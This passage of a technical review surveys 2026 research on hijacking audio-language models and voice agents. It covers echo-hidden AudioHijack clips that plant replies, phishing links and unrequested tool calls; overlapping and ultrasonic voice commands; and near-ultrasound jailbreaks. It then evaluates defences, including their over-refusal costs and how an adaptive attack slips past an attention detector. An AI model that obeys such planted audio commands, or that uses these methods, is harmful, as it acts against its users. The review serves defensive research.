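where $R$ is the set of tokens in the planted reply, $A$ the set of audio tokens, and $w_{ij}$ the attention that reply token $i$ gives to audio token $j$. (A head is one of several parts of a layer that each distribute attention separately.) The search penalises any clip for which $W$ falls below a chosen level $\kappa$.

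Chen and colleagues hide the change in the clip's echoes instead of adding a perturbation. They cut the clip into short frames and convolve each with its own echo pattern, which starts as the measured impulse response of a real room. Unlike a real room's echoes, these patterns vary slightly from frame to frame, and the variations carry the attack. The program then smooths the joins and restores the original loudness. Because silence produces no echo, the change is loud only where the clip is loud, apart from a short tail. Added noise of the kind used in 2018 isn't limited in this way and can stand out in pauses.

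The complete search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\ell\big(f(q,\hat x),\,y\big)\Big] + \alpha\,\lVert \hat x - x*h_0\rVert + \beta\,\max(\kappa - W,\;0)$$

where $\hat x$ is the altered clip, $x$ the host clip, $q$ a possible request, $y$ the planted reply and $h_0$ the real room's impulse response. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much natural echo and attention matter relative to the reply.

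In tests on Voxtral-Mini, clips made for a single request caused the intended behaviour in 18% to 65% of trials with other requests, while clips made for many requests did so in at least 77%. The attention penalty raised the success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points for single-request clips, but by only 1 to 14 points for the others. Attention to the audio rose during the search even without the penalty, so most of the success seems to come from averaging over requests, while the penalty seems to speed up the process.

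### Results on 13 open models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Three use discrete tokens, nine use continuous features and one uses both. The researchers tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming that the audio is empty or that the model cannot hear it;
- refusing an innocent request;
- stating something false;
- giving the user a phishing link;
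- taking on a different persona, such as a pirate;
- calling a tool that the user did not ask for.

For the five kinds of behaviour that involve no tools, the researchers tried to make each model give ten different replies, and tested every altered clip with 100 requests not used in the search. Across these 13,000 trials, the success rate ranged from 84% to 94% depending on the kind of behaviour, as judged by three language models. The trials apparently used about 130 altered clips, one for each pairing of model and reply, so they are good evidence that a clip works with different requests but weaker evidence that the method works with different recordings.

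SpeechGPT was the exception, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 sound tokens. The other two token-based models have more than 16,300, which gives an attacker much finer control over what reaches the language model. A small vocabulary is unlikely to be a good defence, though, because it also makes the model represent ordinary speech less precisely. Two other models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, resisted false statements slightly better than most because they sometimes corrected the planted statement later in the same reply.

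Three of the models can call tools, and the researchers gave them tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending email. They planted either the beginning of a sentence agreeing to the task or the structured code of a tool call. The table gives the share of trials in which the model called the right tool with the right details.

| Task | Planted as | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
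|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Code | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Search the web | Sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | Code | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Download a file | Sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Read the calendar and email it | Sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The paper's headline average success rates of 79% to 96% on unseen requests come from this table. Averaged over the three models, web searches planted as code succeeded 96% of the time and the calendar task 79%. The calendar average was lower in large part because Voxtral-Mini asked for confirmation. It called the tools in only 63% of trials, but those calls were nearly always correct.

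The length of the user's request had little effect on the attacks' success. Results varied more with spoken requests than with typed ones, probably because voices and recording conditions differ. Short host clips were harder to use. Making the model choose its words more randomly reduced the success of tool attacks most, since one wrong character can make a tool call fail.

### Longer recordings

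A podcast can last an hour, and the altered part has to influence the model despite all the other audio. Chen and colleagues placed 15 seconds of altered sound in recordings of company earnings calls and tried to make Gemma-3n claim that it could not hear anything.

| Length of recording | 1 min | 3 min | 5 min | 7 min | 9 min | 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 97% | 85% | 76% | 73% | 63% | 58% |

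Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate from 58% to 89%, so an attacker can compensate for a longer recording by altering more of it. Ten minutes was the longest recording the researchers' two graphics cards could handle. Gemma-3n was also the smallest model in the study, and it is simple to make a model claim to hear nothing. The test does not show whether an attack that triggers a tool call would work as well in a long recording.

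Computing the change took 32 minutes for the one-minute recording and 107 minutes for the ten-minute one. The first figure agrees with the half hour that lead author Meng Chen mentioned, according to AI-Radar. The attacker computes the change once and can then use the clip on any number of people.

### What a listener would notice

Chen and colleagues compared their reverberation with two ways of adding a perturbation. These are the results for speech clips:

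| Change to the clip | Clip relative to change | Estimated quality (maximum about 4.5) | Estimated intelligibility (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added, with a limit on each sample | 9.9 dB | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Added, with a penalty on total energy | 22.2 dB | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| Reverberation | 29.3 dB | 3.16 | 0.92 |

Music hid the change best by the first measure, at 30.1 decibels, since it often contains reverberation already.

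The comparison favours reverberation, because its figures leave out the natural echo. They show whether the result resembles ordinary echo, but a listener who knows the original podcast, recorded in a studio with hardly any echo, might still notice a change.

No people took part in any of the experiments, so the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title rests on computed measures. Such measures have misled researchers before, as with the perturbations at −32 decibels that Vadillo and Santana found easy to detect. Press coverage has gone further, as in CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, but anyone can hear the recording that carries the attack. People would probably mistake the change to the recording for room acoustics, and that may be enough to keep them from suspecting an attack.

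### Commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then sent clips to three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as online services. For each kind of misbehaviour, they chose 50 trials that had succeeded on an open model running on their own computers. The success rates therefore measure how often attacks that worked on an open model also worked on the online services.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
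|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| False information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Unrequested tool call | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two services run models with public parameters, and the researchers had made the clips using the public versions. The clips still worked considerably less often on the services, perhaps because the services present tools and instructions to the model in a different format, which the researchers did not know.

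The clips were made using Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Small but a much smaller language model. They still worked on Voxtral-Small about 45% of the time, averaged across the six kinds, so the attack does not depend entirely on the language model it was made for. This gives some support to the worry about shared encoders, though the two models also come from the same company. Phishing links succeeded least often, presumably because a link has to be correct to the last character. With 50 trials, each percentage could easily be off by ten points or more.

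Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack still transfers poorly between unrelated models. An attacker currently needs the parameters of the target or of a closely related model, which is consistent with the results for speech recognisers. A company that keeps its whole model secret, including the audio encoder, has some protection from this method.

The researchers supplied the agents' tools themselves, through the services' programming interfaces, and did not attack a finished product such as a phone assistant. The experiments included no smart speakers, although the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026) lists them among the targets. AI-Radar reports that the team also injected audio into a live voice chat, but the published success rates are all for submitted recordings.

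### What the companies said

Chen and colleagues told Microsoft and Mistral about the problem before publication, and released samples and code for other researchers, according to CyberInsider. Microsoft replied through the magazine IEEE Spectrum. TheGeek.games' *Hidden Audio Commands Could Attack AI Agents* reports that the company thanked the researchers, said such work helps make models more resilient, and pointed out that developers often add further safety layers around a model.

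Microsoft's point is reasonable. Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation stopped many of the planted emails, and a developer can require confirmation for every email whatever the model does. But this leaves the protection to each developer and does little about misbehaviour that needs no tool, such as a false summary or a phishing link in the reply.

### Instructions under the user's own voice

AudioHijack requires a user to submit the altered recording. But a device listening to its user also picks up anyone else in the room. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker's instruction overlaps with the user's. In one example, the user asks to turn up the air conditioning while the hidden instruction is to switch off the burglar alarm.

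The researchers generated 2,160 clips in which synthetic voices give the two instructions together. The clips cover eight areas of use, including banking, navigation and the smart home. Ten methods disguise the attacker's voice. Some are meant to make it inaudible, some to make it sound like noise, and some to leave it audible but hard for the user to understand. The attacker's instruction opens with a phrase that imitates a status message, for example one suggesting that the previous task is finished. Average success ranged from 20% to 61% depending on the phrase.

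The attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues tested 11 models with simulated tools, and a language model judged whether each agent had followed the attacker's instructions. The table gives averages over the 11 models and shows Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable, separately.

| Disguise | Followed the attacker, all models | Followed the attacker, Gemini 3 Pro | Carried out the user's request, all models |
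|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier wave | 81.6% | 92.0% | 11.6% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 91.0% | 18.3% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 90.5% | 17.1% |
| Other high-frequency sound | 70.6% | 86.5% | 34.3% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 70.5% | 27.8% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 74.0% | 18.1% |
| Changed speed | 42.3% | 78.5% | 27.1% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 33.0% | 66.0% | 33.1% |
| Inverted spectrum | 7.6% | 26.0% | 42.2% |
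| Whisper | 5.8% | 16.0% | 22.6% |
| Average | 49.4% | 69.1% | 25.2% |

The paper's abstract gives the 69.1% of trials in which Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker, but the average for all the models was about 20 points lower. Without an attack, the models carried out 76% of users' requests. Gemini 3 Pro also did what the user wanted in 41.0% of the attack trials. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so it must have done both in at least a tenth of trials, and users whose own requests succeed have less reason to suspect an attack.

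The top row is hard to interpret. An audio file does not pass through a microphone that could turn ultrasound back into speech, and speech models usually discard everything above 8 kHz. The clips presumably simulated what a microphone would have recorded, although Liu and colleagues do not explain this. If so, the 81.6% measures how readily the models obey a second, fairly clear voice, not whether ultrasound would deliver that voice.

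The researchers also played the audio through a loudspeaker half a metre from the device. Average success fell from 69% when the loudspeaker pointed straight at the device to 28% when it stood at a right angle. Instructions in a foreign language worked in 10 of 12 combinations of three models and four distances from 2 to 5 metres, though the researchers describe these as single cases, not measured rates.

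### How hidden the second voice is

The disguises that sound most discreet almost never worked. These were whispering and inverting the spectrum, which makes speech sound like distorted background noise. The audible methods that worked were pulses and foreign speech, which a person in the room can plainly hear.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, aged 20 to 40. Each spoke to a Doubao AI Smartphone, a Chinese phone with a built-in agent, without knowing when or how an attack would come. The volunteers seldom noticed the ultrasonic attacks, about 60% of which succeeded. They often noticed the noise-like sounds. With dialect and similar disguises, they tended to notice a voice but not understand the command. This depends on the listener, since someone who speaks the foreign language used in an attack would understand it.

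So the attack that was both effective and hard to notice was the ultrasonic one, and for that the researchers used a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, much as Zhang and colleagues had in 2017. The new part is the target. In one demonstration, an ultrasonic command made the Doubao phone start sharing its user's location and send the link to the attacker by text message, while the user was asking about the weather and a travel route. (The paper's text calls the office noisy, and its illustration calls it quiet.)

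The researchers reported their findings to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen but say they cannot claim that either company has confirmed or fixed the problem.

An audible attack might still work in a café, where a stranger's voice attracts no attention. The agent has to determine whether the speaker is authorized to instruct it. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that hearing an instruction correctly does not establish who gave it or whether it was meant for the agent. They add that an agent with long-term memory may store such an instruction and act on it in a later conversation. Neither AudioHijack nor the overlapping-speech experiments tested this possibility.

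### Long prompts by near-ultrasound

Ultrasonic attacks on older assistants delivered short commands, such as "turn on airplane mode". Prompts for language models can run to several sentences, and distortion that leaves a short command intelligible may garble a longer prompt. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how typical microphones distort near-ultrasound and shaped the signal in advance to compensate. Their attack uses the same squaring effect as DolphinAttack but needs simpler equipment, because consumer loudspeakers can play the sound.

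To test jailbreaks over this channel, the researchers played 50 harmful requests and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 1. On GLM-4-Air, a commercial model, the score for not refusing reached 0.94. On Grok-4 it was 0.78 from 1 metre and 0.76 from 4 metres, the longest distance tried, and moderate background noise made little difference. The attacker needs an open model to prepare the prompts but no access to the target.

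These results are less alarming for voice products than they look, because the researchers did not attack the companies' own voice apps. They recorded the sound, transcribed it with a separate commercial service, and gave Grok-4, GLM-4-Air and DeepSeek only the transcript. Of two models that take in sound directly, GLM-4-Voice scored 0.98 and Qwen-Omni-Turbo scored 0.58.

A hidden jailbreak is also an odd goal for an attacker, because anyone who wants forbidden answers can ask for them aloud, and a third party gains little when someone else's assistant gives them. Ling and colleagues treat jailbreaks as an example and argue that the same channel could carry commands to an agent. That seems likely, since a cascade needs only a clear transcript, but they did not test it.

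They have better evidence than the other two studies on whether people can hear the signal. They had 32 people, aged 21 to 63, listen to background sound with and without the hidden signal, then decide which of the two a further sample matched. Guessing would be right half the time, and the participants were right 47.5% to 52.5% of the time in all five settings, including a quiet one. However, the study included no children or teenagers, who are most likely to hear this kind of signal.

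The researchers sent the affected companies technical reports before publication.

### Access, distance and audibility

| | AudioHijack | Overlapping speech | Sirens' Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Parameters of the target or a close relative | None | None of the target, but an open model for preparation |
| Route | A recording that the user submits | A loudspeaker near the device while the user speaks | A consumer loudspeaker near the device |
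| Longest distance tested | Does not apply | 5 m, with foreign speech | 4 m |
| What people hear | The recording with some echo | Nothing, a strange noise or a voice, depending on the disguise | Nothing, in a test with adults |
| Listening test | None | 20 people | 32 people |
| Effect tested | Wrong replies and tool calls | Simulated tool calls, and actions on one phone | Forbidden answers |

AudioHijack is the hardest of the three to prepare but the easiest to spread, because one file can reach everyone who downloads it, at any distance. The other two require a loudspeaker within a few metres of the victim, though the attacker does not have to own it.

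All three hide the sound but not the agent's reply. In Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent announces that it has turned off the alarm or forwarded the messages. An attentive user would then learn of the attack, in time to turn the alarm back on but perhaps too late to recall an email. SurfingAttack had dealt with this in 2020 by first turning down the phone's volume.

Gemini 3 Pro is the newest major commercial model in these studies, so they don't show how later models would respond. Among Google's models, the more capable ones were easier to hijack with overlapping speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the attacker in 27% of trials, 2.5 Flash in 51%, 2.5 Pro in 60% and 3 Pro in 69%. Their scores on users' requests without an attack rose in the same order, from 42% to 93%, and a model that misunderstands its user will also misunderstand the attacker. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 93.5%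 on ordinary requests, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, and followed the attacker in only 45% of trials, so a model can evidently understand speech well without obeying attackers as often.

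## 2025–2026: Defences for audio-language models and voice agents

The researchers who hijacked voice agents in 2026 also tried to stop their own attacks. Many defences for speech recognisers compare transcripts, a method that is hard to apply to audio-language models because they can answer the same request correctly in many ways. Several newer defences therefore come from work on text models, where planted instructions were a problem earlier.

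### Warning the model

Chen and colleagues tested a warning prompt as a defence against their AudioHijack attack. The prompt warned Voxtral-Mini about planted instructions and gave examples of ordinary and hijacked exchanges. They then reused clips they had made to attack the model without the warning. The attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and by more for refusals and phishing links.

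The clips are designed to work whatever text accompanies them, including a warning, and to draw the model's attention away from that text.

Warnings seem to help text agents more. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks and read untrusted documents. Instructions planted in these documents led to unsafe tool use in 82.5% of runs without a defence and 25.6% with a warning in the prompt. Perhaps a warned model can recognise a written instruction, whereas an AudioHijack clip need not contain any words.

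Warnings also work better against jailbreaks, but they have a drawback. On their ten open models, Feng and colleagues tried a defensive prompt and VoiceShield, a Whisper-based classifier that blocks harmful speech before it reaches the model.

| Defence | Role play | Changed voice | Changed waveform | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 45.8% | 22.3% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 16.2% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 30.7% |
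| Defensive prompt | 9.7% | 9.8% | 2.2% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield cut the success rate of common jailbreak phrasing from 17.6% to 0.4%, but had little effect on requests in a changed voice, for which the attacker had up to 20 tries. The defensive prompt stopped far more attacks, but it also made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. These requests were on similar topics to the harmful ones, so refusals would be less common in ordinary use.

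### Asking the model to check its reply

Chen and colleagues also had the model compare its reply with the user's request and report any mismatch. This caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of ordinary replies. It did better with openly malicious replies, but almost never worked when the reply was a refusal or a claim to have heard nothing, because such replies still look like answers to the user's request. The check also relies on the same model that the attack has just fooled.

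A second pass was more effective in *NetInjectBench*, where it excluded the untrusted material and reduced unsafe tool use to 10.0%. A checker for a voice agent could likewise receive only the user's request and the proposed tool call. It could then detect an email the user didn't request, but not a false summary of a recording, because it would not have access to the recording.

### Distorting or masking the audio

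WaveGuard, which detected most existing attacks on speech recognisers in 2021, performed poorly here. Chen and colleagues tested four of its distortions: rounding, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding. They measured how much each distortion changed the model's probabilities for its output, rather than comparing transcripts. All four distortions had AUC scores below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

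They suggest that the distortions fail to remove changes made through echo and that the probabilities are too unstable to be a good signal. Their test did not include conversion to a mel spectrogram, which was the hardest distortion to defeat in 2021, so it does not show that WaveGuard's strongest version would fail.

They had more success with masking, which hides some of the audio tokens and measures the change in the output:

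$$D = \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, p)$$

Here $p$ and $p_m$ are the model's output probabilities before and after masking, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how many tokens were masked. Even at the best setting, a threshold that missed 21% of attacks raised false alarms on 21% of ordinary clips.

### Separating two voices

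When an attacker speaks over the user, a defence can look for the second voice. Liu and colleagues, who tested overlapping instructions on 11 models, built a system called CADV (Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification) that does this before the agent receives the audio:

1. Split the recording into two tracks, and ignore the second if it is too quiet.
2. Use a speaker-recognition model to judge whether the two tracks come from the same person. The threshold depends on how loud the second track is.
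3. Transcribe the second track, and ignore it if it is very short or contains only sounds such as laughter.
4. Block the request if a second voice remains and has said something meaningful.

The user does not have to record a voice sample in advance. CADV cut the attacks' average success rate across the ten disguises from 49.4% to 13.9%. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, it also did better than two prompt-based defences, which act only after the model has taken in the mixture of voices.

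| Disguise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier wave | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Other high-frequency sound | 70.6% | 2.3% |

The ultrasonic attack, which people seldom noticed, remained the most successful. This seems inconsistent with the researchers' statement that CADV detects ultrasonic attacks especially well, with detection rates above 80% for several disguises. If CADV blocked over 80% of the ultrasonic clips, fewer than 20% could succeed.

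Liu and colleagues measured false alarms by playing ordinary requests with recorded background noise, using 200 requests for each place. CADV wrongly blocked none at a station, 0.5% in traffic, 1% on a bus and 1.5% in a park. It blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking. An audible attack is least conspicuous in these crowded places. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, but acknowledge that this makes the agent less convenient.

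The tests of CADV did not include an attacker who imitates or replays the user's own voice, which should defeat its comparison of speakers. Such attacks are realistic, since SurfingAttack had already used a synthetic copy of a phone owner's voice in 2020. CADV also does not defend against AudioHijack, whose clips do not need a second speaker.

### A sturdier tokeniser

A fault in how an audio-language model turns sound into codes or features affects everything after that stage. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked this stage by making the features of altered speech as unlike those of the original as possible:

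$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda_1 \sum_k \cos\big(f_k(x),\, f_k(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda_2\, M(x,\delta) + \lambda_3 \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_i|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The functions $f_k$ are a speech tokeniser, HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and the MFCC calculation. $M$ penalises any part of the perturbation above the masking threshold. This attack only moves the functions' outputs away from the correct ones, so it garbles speech but cannot insert an instruction. Ziv and colleagues had instead moved an encoder's output towards a chosen command.

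On audiobook recordings, the perturbations raised the error rates of seven recognisers not used in the search, three of them commercial, from below 4% to between 20% and 64%. The speech had only about 43 times the power of the perturbation, so the perturbation was far louder than AudioHijack's changes.

Cleaning the audio only partly helped. On another collection of English speech, the recogniser VibeVoice had an error rate of 104% under attack (inserted words can take the rate above 100%). Converting the audio to a mel spectrogram and back reduced the rate to 59%. The best method, a diffusion model called AudioPure, reduced it to 22%, but also raised the error rate on speech with ordinary random noise from about 4% to 9%. The attackers did not recompute their perturbations for any of these methods, and doing so would probably cause more errors.

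The researchers then trained a new tokeniser, ROSETok. Given noisy speech, it learns to reconstruct the clean recording and to produce features that match those of Whisper's encoder for the clean version. A second round of training used 2,000 recordings altered by the attack itself. They tested it by connecting each tokeniser to a small language model that had to understand short spoken commands:

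| Tokeniser | Clean speech | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, first round | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, both rounds | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken, which was designed to resist noise, handled random noise almost perfectly but performed badly under the attack. ROSETok performed much better, even before it was trained on the attack. But its best score was against the same attack method used in its second round of training, and the researchers did not test it against an adaptive attack.

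The scores also come from the features before they are converted into codes. StableToken's score under attack fell from 35.0 to 27.9 when the language model received the codes instead, and ROSETok's score might also fall. The experiment did not include planted instructions. A developer replacing the tokeniser in an existing product would have to retrain the language model to use the new one.

### Looking for unusual attention

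AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention to the audio, which leaves a trace inside the model. For each layer and head, Chen and colleagues subtracted the attention that the reply gave to the user's request from the attention it gave to the audio:

$$D_{\text{attn}} = W_{\text{audio}} - W_{\text{request}}$$

They reduced the resulting list of numbers to a few dimensions and trained a simple classifier to separate hijacked replies from ordinary ones. The classifier had a precision of 0.98 (98% of its alarms were correct) and a recall of 0.93 (it caught 93% of attacks). The check needs at least the start of a reply, but it could still run before the agent carries out a tool call.

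The researchers then tested an adaptive attack, in which the search demanded less attention to the audio and so left a fainter trace. Precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, meaning that almost a third of the attacks escaped detection. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

This was also a weak test, because it changed only one setting. A more determined attacker could include the classifier's output in the search and penalise any clip the classifier finds suspicious. In 2018, the detector based on cutting clips short withstood its designers' own adaptive attacks, but it failed completely against a better one two years later.

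### Turning recognised danger into a refusal

AEGIS, the defence by Liao and colleagues, uses their finding that a model's middle layers still contain information about risk when a jailbreak succeeds. A small network reads one of these layers and gives the request a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, AEGIS changes the model's internal state $h$ in later layers:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g\, B(Ah)$$

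$A$ and $B$ are small matrices trained to encourage refusal, and $\alpha$ increases until the model is likely enough to refuse. The original model's parameters stay the same.

Across six models and three collections of jailbreaks, AEGIS reduced the average share of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4% when the models had trained on other examples from the same collections. When the researchers left the tested collection out of training, the average was 2.6%. On Voxtral-Small, however, the unsafe share fell only from 18.9% to 10.3% on one unseen collection and from 22.8% to 13.2% on another.

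The researchers describe the increase in refusals of harmless requests as marginal. It averaged 6.3 percentage points, from a baseline of about 17%. The rate nearly doubled for Gemma 4 E4B, from 10.8% to 21.2%, and more than tripled for Voxtral-Small, from 3.2% to 10.9%. The test uses harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it exaggerates the refusals most users would experience.

Liao and colleagues also compared AEGIS with other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The first three columns give the share of unsafe replies on each collection. AEGIS had not trained on the collection being tested.

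| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Increase in harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| Transcribing with Whisper first | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | 1.4 points |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | 12.0 points |
| SARSteer, which also alters internal states | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | 41.6 points |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.3 points |

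Transcribing the speech first nearly eliminated the success of SACRED-Bench attacks, which hide requests in conversations between several speakers, but almost doubled the success rate of JALMBench attacks. Some JALMBench requests have harmful words spelled out, and a clean transcript may have made them easier for the model to understand.

AEGIS has not been tested against an adaptive attack. An attacker who knows the model's parameters could search for audio that both lowers the risk score and produces the forbidden answer. AEGIS is also unlikely to stop most injections, because the requests they contain are usually harmless in themselves.

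### Confirmation before action

A voice agent can do less damage if a fooled model cannot act without the user's approval. The best evidence from AudioHijack is the two-step calendar task, where the attack succeeded in only 59% of trials on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked before sending the email. The extra step alone does not explain the low rate, because on the other two models, attacks that planted a sentence succeeded at least as often on the calendar task as on the file-download task.

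This shows that asking the user can interrupt an attack, but Voxtral-Mini still sent the email in more than half of the trials. The software did not require the model to ask, and the attackers had not tried to stop it from asking. The trials also do not show how many users would have said yes.

A reliable confirmation message has to come from outside the model, because a model that wrote its own could describe an email to a stranger as a backup. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate a web browser. The browser builds the message from the pending action itself, displays it where web pages and the model cannot alter it, and checks just before execution that the action is still the one the user approved.

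If a voice assistant asks for spoken confirmation, an attacker who can plant a command can also plant the reply. The phone malware of 2014 did this by playing "OK". Confirming with a tap on a screen would be safer, but many smart speakers have no screen.

People also tire of being asked to approve an agent's actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the methods products use to ask less often either give the agent more freedom or depend on some other protection. One such method runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach, and automatically approves actions inside it. Anthropic reports that this cut approval requests in its coding tool, Claude Code, by 84%. But an email has to leave the sandbox, so a voice agent would still need to ask before sending one.

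### Limiting tools and tracking where sound came from

The software around the model can also restrict which tools it may call. In *NetInjectBench*, a fixed list of allowed tools reduced unsafe tool use to 5.0%, a lower rate than with any of the prompt-based defences. The list does not depend on the model recognising an attack, but it can block legitimate work, so the rate of unsafe tool use alone is not enough to judge the defence by.

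A more flexible approach is to treat third-party material as data. Microsoft (2025) describes Spotlighting, a method that marks untrusted input so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Spotlighting left unsafe tool use at 18.3% in *NetInjectBench*, probably because the model can still follow instructions in the marked input.

Other systems enforce the separation outside the model. In their survey of audio agents, Wang and colleagues describe CaMeL, which works out the permitted steps from the user's request and prevents untrusted content from adding to them. If the user asks for a summary of a podcast, those steps don't include sending an email, so the software would block one even if the clip had fooled the model. This should stop AudioHijack's unrequested tool calls, but not misbehaviour that needs no tool.

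This approach works less well when the user speaks the request, because an attacker's voice can reach the microphone at the same time and become part of the instruction that the system trusts. Wang and colleagues note that most of these controls were designed for text agents and rarely take account of who spoke or whom the speaker was addressing. The agent would have to keep that information attached to the words as it turns sound into a plan and then into a tool call. Identifying the speaker correctly would still not be enough to authorise a request, since a child may be a genuine user of a smart speaker without being allowed to unlock the front door.

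### What the defences cost

| Defence | Threat | Cost in ordinary use | Access needed | Adaptive attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning with examples | Injection | Longer prompt | Prompt | No |
| Model checks its reply | Injection | 4% false alarms and another model call | Prompt | No |
| Token masking | Injection | 21% false alarms if it misses 21% of attacks | Audio tokens and output probabilities | No |
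| Attention detector | Injection | Probably about 2% false alarms | Model's internal attention | Yes, a mild one |
| CADV | Overlapping speech | 0% to 35% false alarms and three extra models | Incoming audio | No |
| ROSETok | Garbled speech | Retraining the language model | Whole model | No |
| VoiceShield | Jailbreaks | 13.6 points more refusals and 0.14 seconds' delay | Incoming audio | Only repeated tries |
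| Defensive prompt | Jailbreaks | 29.0 points more refusals | Prompt | Only repeated tries |
| AEGIS | Jailbreaks | 6.3 points more refusals | Model's internal states | No |

The attention detector's 2% false-alarm rate is an estimate that assumes the test had equal numbers of hijacked and ordinary clips. In practice, attacks would be rare. If one recording in 1,000 contained an attack, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it caught, and the model's check of its own reply would raise about 140. Either might be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent ask before sending an email, but not if it makes the agent reject the recording.

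The choice of defence also depends on access to the model. A company that runs its own model can inspect its attention or install AEGIS, but a developer who rents a model through an online service usually cannot, and has to rely on prompts, filters for incoming audio and control over the tools.
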